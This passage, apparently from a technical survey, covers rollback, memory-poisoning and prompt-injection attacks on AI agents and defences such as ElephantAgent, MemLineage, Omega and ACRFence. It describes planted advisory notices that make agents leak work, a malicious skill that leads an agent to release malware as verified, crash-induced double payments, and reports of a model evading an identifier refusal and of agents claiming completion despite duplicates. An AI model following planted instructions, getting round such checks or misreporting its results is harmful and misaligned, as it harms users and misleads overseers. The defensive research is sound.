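Jin and colleagues demonstrated the third case with an agent that consulted an outside advisory about a software package. The attacker had added a notice to the advisory, asking the agent to include its current work in its next request. ElephantAgent recorded the notice as part of the transcript in all ten trials.

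A host can use the same route without controlling any outside service. In another test, the advisory was a workspace file, which the host rewrote between two queries. The notice entered the transcript when the agent read the file, and every digest check passed because ordinary workspace files are outside the protected state. An organisation that listed its approved reviewers in such a file would have to add it to the protected notes to guard against the host restoring an old list.

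Content checks can also fail. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works when an attacker plants a few entries, but fails when the attacker floods the memory with false entries that agree with one another. The false entries then form the consensus, so the filter has no outliers to flag.

MemLineage instead tracks where each memory came from. If the agent saves a summary of an untrusted web page, the summary inherits the page's untrusted label, and the system can block a payment that relies on it. In Ouyang and Hou's simulated tests, this stopped all three types of planted memory, whereas signatures alone stopped only one. The result depends on recognising which earlier entries influenced a new one. By default, the system trusts an entry with no strong link to any earlier one, so an attacker who hides the link can get around the block.

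MemLineage and ElephantAgent would complement each other. If ElephantAgent's protected state included MemLineage's log, the host could no longer restore an old log, and planted text would still carry its label.

### Removing a planted instruction

ElephantAgent's history also helps users recover from attacks that its check cannot stop. In all ten trials of the advisory tests, another model, GPT-6 Astra, read the verified history and correctly identified step 3 of 5 as the point where the notice entered. The user then restored the snapshot from step 2, which took a median of 1.8 seconds. GPT-6 Astra raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions.

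To restore a snapshot, the guard closes the old ledger with an entry that matches no possible state, then starts a new ledger from the clean state. Without that closing entry, the host could bring back the contaminated memory, and it would still pass a check against the old ledger. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works had any means of rolling an agent back.

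The auditor's task was easy in these tests because the sessions were short and the notice was an undisguised request for data. An instruction that stayed hidden for months would be harder to find, and restoring a snapshot from before it arrived would also undo months of legitimate changes. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a faithfully restored checkpoint can be unsafe to resume from.

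### Omega's log and its missing counter

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which covers more of the agent's surroundings than ElephantAgent does. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP, isolates them from one another, and runs the language model on a confidential GPU. In ElephantAgent's tests, the agent's context went to DeepSeek's own service.

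Omega keeps long-term memory in a component called AgentStore, which maintains a log for each application. When an agent saves its state, AgentStore adds a number from a trusted monotonic counter, encrypts and authenticates the entry, and writes it to the host's disk. When the agent reads the state back, AgentStore decrypts the entry and checks its integrity and counter number.

The protection against rollback depends entirely on the counter, but Bodea and colleagues cite three earlier designs, including ROTE, without saying which one Omega would use. They also do not say whether AgentStore advances the counter before or after writing the entry, or what happens if the power fails between the two steps. Omega includes a virtual TPM, but it runs inside the same virtual machine, so a counter stored there would itself need protection against rollback whenever the machine restarted.

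AgentStore's freshness is a design goal without experimental support. The description of the prototype does not mention a counter. The evaluation measures response times, start-up, attestation, communication, memory use and policy enforcement, but does not test AgentStore or attempt a rollback. The formal verification covers only attestation. The prototype also lacked the hardware privilege levels meant to separate agents from the trusted software.

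| | ElephantAgent | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the latest state | Ledger on other machines | Trusted counter of unspecified type |
| What the record covers | Tool descriptions, instructions, transcript and notes, in one digest | Individual log entries |
| Recovery from a crash between the two writes | Sealed pending record | No procedure given |
| Rollback tests | None of 10 attempts succeeded | None reported |

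Another part of Omega could have stopped the leak to Reviewer-A. Users can send a policy with each request that lists the tools and servers the agent may contact, and Omega enforces it outside the agent. A policy that allowed only Reviewer-B would block the call even if the agent had read version 1 of AGENTS.md. Because the policy arrives with the request, the host has no stored copy to roll back. In tests, policies stopped all attacks of five types that otherwise succeeded at least 90 percent of the time. For one type, this depended on the user refusing a suspicious action. However, users have to know the current rule to write the policy, and instruction files are partly meant to spare them from having to know it.

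### Where the two systems stand

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, May 2026) surveys confidential computing for agents and lists stale state among the practical limits of TEEs. Of the seven systems it compares in detail, none fully provides freshness. Omega and three others provide it partially, and the remaining three, which protect only the running of a model, do not address it. The survey's definition of freshness mainly concerns attestations and messages between agents, so Omega's rating does not directly assess AgentStore.

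ElephantAgent appeared after the survey and supplies the missing mechanism for the memory of a single agent. It does not protect vector stores, which Forough and colleagues identify as another gap. These are large databases that an agent searches for passages similar in meaning to its query, and the survey found that no deployed confidential computing framework protects them. Hashing a whole database at every query would be too slow. A hash tree like the one Modelwrap uses for weights, with its root in the protected state, would let the guard verify only the passages it retrieves. If the host ran the search, though, the tree would show that each returned passage was current but not that the host had returned every relevant one. The host could then hide the entry that withdrew Reviewer-A's approval without restoring any old data.

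## Restoring an Agent on Purpose: Repeated Payments and Reused Approvals

ElephantAgent stops a hostile host from restoring an agent's old memory. But developers and users also restore agents to earlier states on purpose, and most agent frameworks offer this as a normal feature. Even though the checkpoint is authentic and the person restoring it is entitled to do so, the restored agent can still pay a bill twice or reuse an approval, because restoring the agent doesn't undo its payments, emails or deletions.

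### What a checkpoint restores

People restore agents to recover from a crash, undo a mistake or try another approach. In Google's Agent Development Kit, the user can undo an earlier request and everything after it. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* explains that the model then "effectively forgets" the undone exchanges, and leaves it to developers to restore any outside systems that the agent's tools changed. Anthropic warns that rewinding its coding agent, Claude Code, also does not undo changes that shell commands made to files on the user's computer.

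Wu and colleagues, who published *Safe to Resume?* in August 2026, studied five systems in detail:

- LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation and the progress of the workflow, but not the files the agent works on.
- Hermes and Cline save project files. Cline can restore the files, the task history or both, while Hermes restores the files and removes only the latest turn of the conversation.
- E2B saves a whole isolated machine, including its files, memory and running programs.

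None of them can restore a bank's records or a mail server's settings.

### A $500 transfer that happens twice

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how a dishonest payee could exploit this:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The framework saves a checkpoint just before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a random reference number and sends the request. The bank completes the transfer.
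3. The agent asks a receipt service to confirm it. Bob controls this service, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
4. The framework automatically restores the checkpoint, in which the transfer has not happened yet.
5. The agent makes up a new reference number and sends the request again. The bank treats it as a new transfer, and Bob now has $1,000.

Bob can crash the agent repeatedly and collect another $500 each time. The bank's records look normal because every transfer has its own reference number.

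Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The restore therefore caused the duplicates, but a test with one model and one simulated bank cannot establish how often they would occur elsewhere.

### Why request identifiers fail

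The reference number was meant to prevent a repeated payment. Many payment services let the caller attach an identifier to each request. If a later request has the same identifier, the service returns the first result instead of paying again. This works only if the caller reuses the identifier when it retries.

An ordinary program that drew a new random number after a restart would have the same problem, which is one reason Memoir requires programs to be deterministic. With a language model, the whole request can change, including the wording and the order of steps. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not fully prevent this, because small rounding differences on a GPU can still change the text.

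Even a model that remembers its earlier attempt may not reuse the identifier. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) had a small open model label each action with an identifier while it recovered from errors in its own code. The identifiers did not measurably reduce the harm in 17 test cases. In one version of the test, the software reported three times that an identifier already belonged to completed work, and each time the model got around the refusal by choosing a new one.

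Stronger models avoid more duplicates if they can still see the failed request. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through nearly 26,000 simulated tasks with faults such as lost replies. When every service accepted identifiers, the share of faulty cases with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without an identifier or changed it when they retried. But the agents in these tests remembered the first attempt and could copy any identifier they had used. Restoring a checkpoint from before the request removes the request and its identifier from the agent's memory.

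### An approval that works twice

Zheng and colleagues also describe an attack by a dishonest employee. A manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent receives a single-use token as proof. The agent deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to when it held the token but had not yet used it, and tells it to delete Bob's data.

If the service checks only the token's signature, it accepts the token again, for the same reason that an old sealed file passes its check. Reusing the token worked in both trials. When the service kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse.

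Putting Alice's name in the token would have protected Bob's data, as long as the service compared the name with the request. It would not prevent a second payment to the same person, because both payments would match the approval.

A single approval can also work several times without a return to old state. LangGraph can pause a workflow until a person approves the next step. In the agent's equivalent of cloning, Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, had up to 16 processes resume the same paused workflow at once. With 16, the approved action ran 16 times in all ten tests. Each process found the approval unused because LangGraph did not record its use until the approved step had finished. Khan fixed this with an add-on that makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting, so that only one can succeed.

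### The defence that ACRFence proposes

ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and look at what the call was meant to do:

- If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without contacting the service.
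- If the call differs, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

In the example, the agent would get the bank's original confirmation back, and Bob would receive $500 once.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but, by their own account, did not implement the defence, although *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists it as a prototype. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call and that an attacker could deceive it.

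Deciding whether two calls have the same purpose is hard even without an attacker. Trofimov and Novikov examined 30 recoveries in which an agent had done harm, and found that blocking calls that repeated the content of earlier ones would have stopped all the harm in 14 to 18 of them. But this rule would also have blocked actions that the task required in 30 recoveries, most of which involved no harm. For example, an agent that empties a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. A language model might distinguish these cases better than a fixed rule, but nobody has measured this for ACRFence.

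The explicit new branch avoids some of this guessing. Khan proves that no system can always handle both accidental repeats and deliberate new attempts correctly if repeated requests carry no marker of their purpose, because the two can look identical. LangGraph mishandles deliberate new attempts. When Khan returned to a checkpoint and changed an approval to a refusal, LangGraph ignored the refusal and acted on the original approval.

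### Execution continuity and its five failures

Wu and colleagues define a broader requirement, execution continuity. Everything relevant to security that an agent carries through a restore, including its decisions, assumptions and past actions, must fit a valid run that was never interrupted. They describe five ways to violate it:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out internal state | An agent records that it has validated a deployment file. After a crash, the record returns but the file reverts to an unchecked template |
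| Parts of the checkpoint come from different times | The agent's history says that a patched file passed its tests, but the restored file is the unpatched one |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes an employee who has since left, and the agent sends that person confidential documents |
| The agent takes a different path the second time | A random selection of tests finds a defect. After a restore, a new selection misses it and the agent releases the software |
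| The checkpoint has no record of an outside effect | An agent obtains a cloud password and crashes before recording it. It then requests another, and the first stays active with nobody tracking it |

The fourth failure resembles the attack on the PIN checker. Someone who can keep restoring the release agent can repeat the random tests until the software passes.

### Attacks on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph

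Wu and colleagues carried out an attack on each of three frameworks. None of the attacks altered a checkpoint or broke the restore function.

The attack on Hermes began with a malicious skill, a file of instructions that the agent follows. The user asked the agent to remove malware from a project and prepare a release. Hermes saved a checkpoint of the infected files before the agent edited them. The agent cleaned the files, and a trusted scanner passed them. Following the skill, the agent then tried to access a file that did not exist and restored the checkpoint to recover from the error. Restoring it brought back the infected files but left the scan result in the agent's history, so the agent released the malware as verified.

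In Cline, an agent was setting up mail forwarding on a test mailbox. It later selected the user's real mailbox for a check that should have changed nothing. A malicious service caused an error during the check, and the user restored the task history to before the forwarding request. The mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so the agent's repeated request started forwarding the user's real mail.

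The attack on LangGraph produced a double payment much like Bob's. The workflow sent the payment and fetched the receipt in a single step, and LangGraph saves its state only when a step finishes. The attacker's receipt service returned an error after the payment went through. LangGraph went back to the state from the start of the step, which recorded the payment as approved but not yet made, and paid again on the same approval.

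### Results from 1,735 executions

To find out how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five frameworks, or 1,735 executions. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per execution with the framework's own function and checked what had changed. The table shows the percentage of executions with each failure:

| Framework | Missing state | Inconsistent parts | Changed outside world | Different path | Forgotten effect |
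|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86 | 0 | 29 | 66 | 5 |
| CrewAI | 95 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| Hermes | 73 | 69 | 13 | 63 | 3 |
| Cline | 82 | 72 | 0 | 79 | 1 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 | Under 1 |
| All five | 67 | 28 | 11 | 68 | 2 |

E2B had neither of the first two failures because it saves files and memory together. Hermes and Cline often combined files and history from different times. Saving more of the machine did not prevent the other three failures, which involve the outside world or the model's variability.

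The researchers counted a change as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. That includes many harmless accidents, so these figures are not rates of successful attack. The researchers also built attacks for 30 of the failures, assuming a malicious skill, and all 30 worked. The figure for forgotten effects is low because most of the tasks involved local files and databases. An agent that mainly pays invoices would have far more opportunities for this failure.

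Trofimov and Novikov give a better idea of how often ordinary errors cause harm. They studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent rewrote the code and tried again without restoring a checkpoint. They estimate that about 25 percent of these recoveries left behind something the task did not allow. Two thirds of the harmful cases they found were duplicates, and the rest were deletions or new mistakes such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one simulated shopping service, and few involved models from 2026.

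### Which remedies belong where

Changing the order of saving and acting does not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 cases when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. A program that writes to a counter and a disk must also choose which to write first, but the agent's action takes effect in someone else's system.

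The remedies therefore have to be in several places:

| Place | Remedy | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The outside service | Record which approvals it has already accepted | Reuse of an approval after a rewind |
| The service and the agent's framework | Use one stable identifier for each intended action | Repeated payments and messages |
| The framework | Log outside effects where a restore cannot remove them | Forgotten effects |
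| The checkpoint system | Restore files and agent history together | Old files with a newer scan result |
| The framework, after a restore | Check outside facts again before acting | Changed mailboxes, recipients or permissions |

The framework should create the identifier, because a model may invent a new one. The framework could create it when the user approves the payment, save it in the checkpoint, and attach it to every attempt. The restored agent would then send the bank the original identifier even if the model worded the request differently. Li's simulated billing service, modelled on the payment company Stripe, rejects a known identifier if the payment details have changed, so a changed amount would cause an error instead of a second payment. If the user wanted to pay Bob twice, the framework would create a second identifier when the user approved the second payment.

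If a service does not accept identifiers, the agent can check whether the first request succeeded before it tries again. Li proves that this cannot always work. If the first request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, the agent sends another, and both take effect. In Li's tests, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5 percent of cases when only the reply was lost, and in 56 percent when the request itself was delayed. Users may not notice, because the agent reported the task as complete in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate.

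The effect log can also leave the outcome of a payment unclear. If the framework logs a payment before sending it and then crashes, the log shows only that the payment may have happened, so the restored agent has to check with the bank. AWS's software repeats interrupted steps by default, but AWS recommends allowing at most one attempt for actions such as charging a card. If the payment doesn't go through on that attempt, a person may have to deal with it.

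Frameworks also need testing, because they do not always behave as documented. LangChain's LangGraph documentation page *Durable execution* advises developers to put each outside action in a separate task, so that a resumed workflow retrieves the saved result instead of repeating the action. This worked when Khan paused and resumed a workflow normally, but not when Khan killed the process after LangGraph had saved a task's result. The restarted workflow ran the task again. CrewAI also repeated completed work, although its documentation rules this out. Its final state looked correct, and only a separate record of outside effects revealed the duplicate.

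### What a monotonic counter can prevent

Neither a monotonic counter nor a ledger such as Nimble would have stopped the double payment in LangGraph, because the attacker crashed the agent before it could save another checkpoint. The latest checkpoint was still the one from just before the payment, so it would have passed a freshness check.

A counter does not help with a deliberate rewind either. If the framework records the rewind as a new step forward, as Rebound does for software releases, the restored state becomes the current one. The record shows who rewound the agent and when, which would help expose the dishonest employee, but the old token is in the agent's memory again.

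| Event | Does a counter on the saved state prevent harm? |
|---|---|
| A host secretly restores an older checkpoint | Yes, the agent refuses to run |
| The agent crashes after a payment but before the next checkpoint | No, the restored checkpoint is the latest |
| A user rewinds the agent and reuses an approval | No, the rewind is authorised |
| A user restores old files but keeps the newer history | Only if one record covers both |
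| An outside service has changed since the checkpoint | No, the counter does not cover the service |
| Someone repeats a random test until it passes | Only if the agent advances the counter before each test and limits the number of attempts |
| Several processes use one approval | Only if each must advance the counter from the same expected value before acting |

ElephantAgent would miss the mismatch in the fourth case unless the user had added the project files to its protected state. If the user had added them, a legitimate restore would have to return the files and the history together.

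A counter can also protect the log of outside effects. An untrusted host that stores the log could restore an old copy without the payment to Bob, and the agent would pay him again. Recording the log's latest digest in a ledger before each payment would prevent this. The ledger must stay current when a user rewinds the agent, so that the agent can still find payments missing from its restored state.
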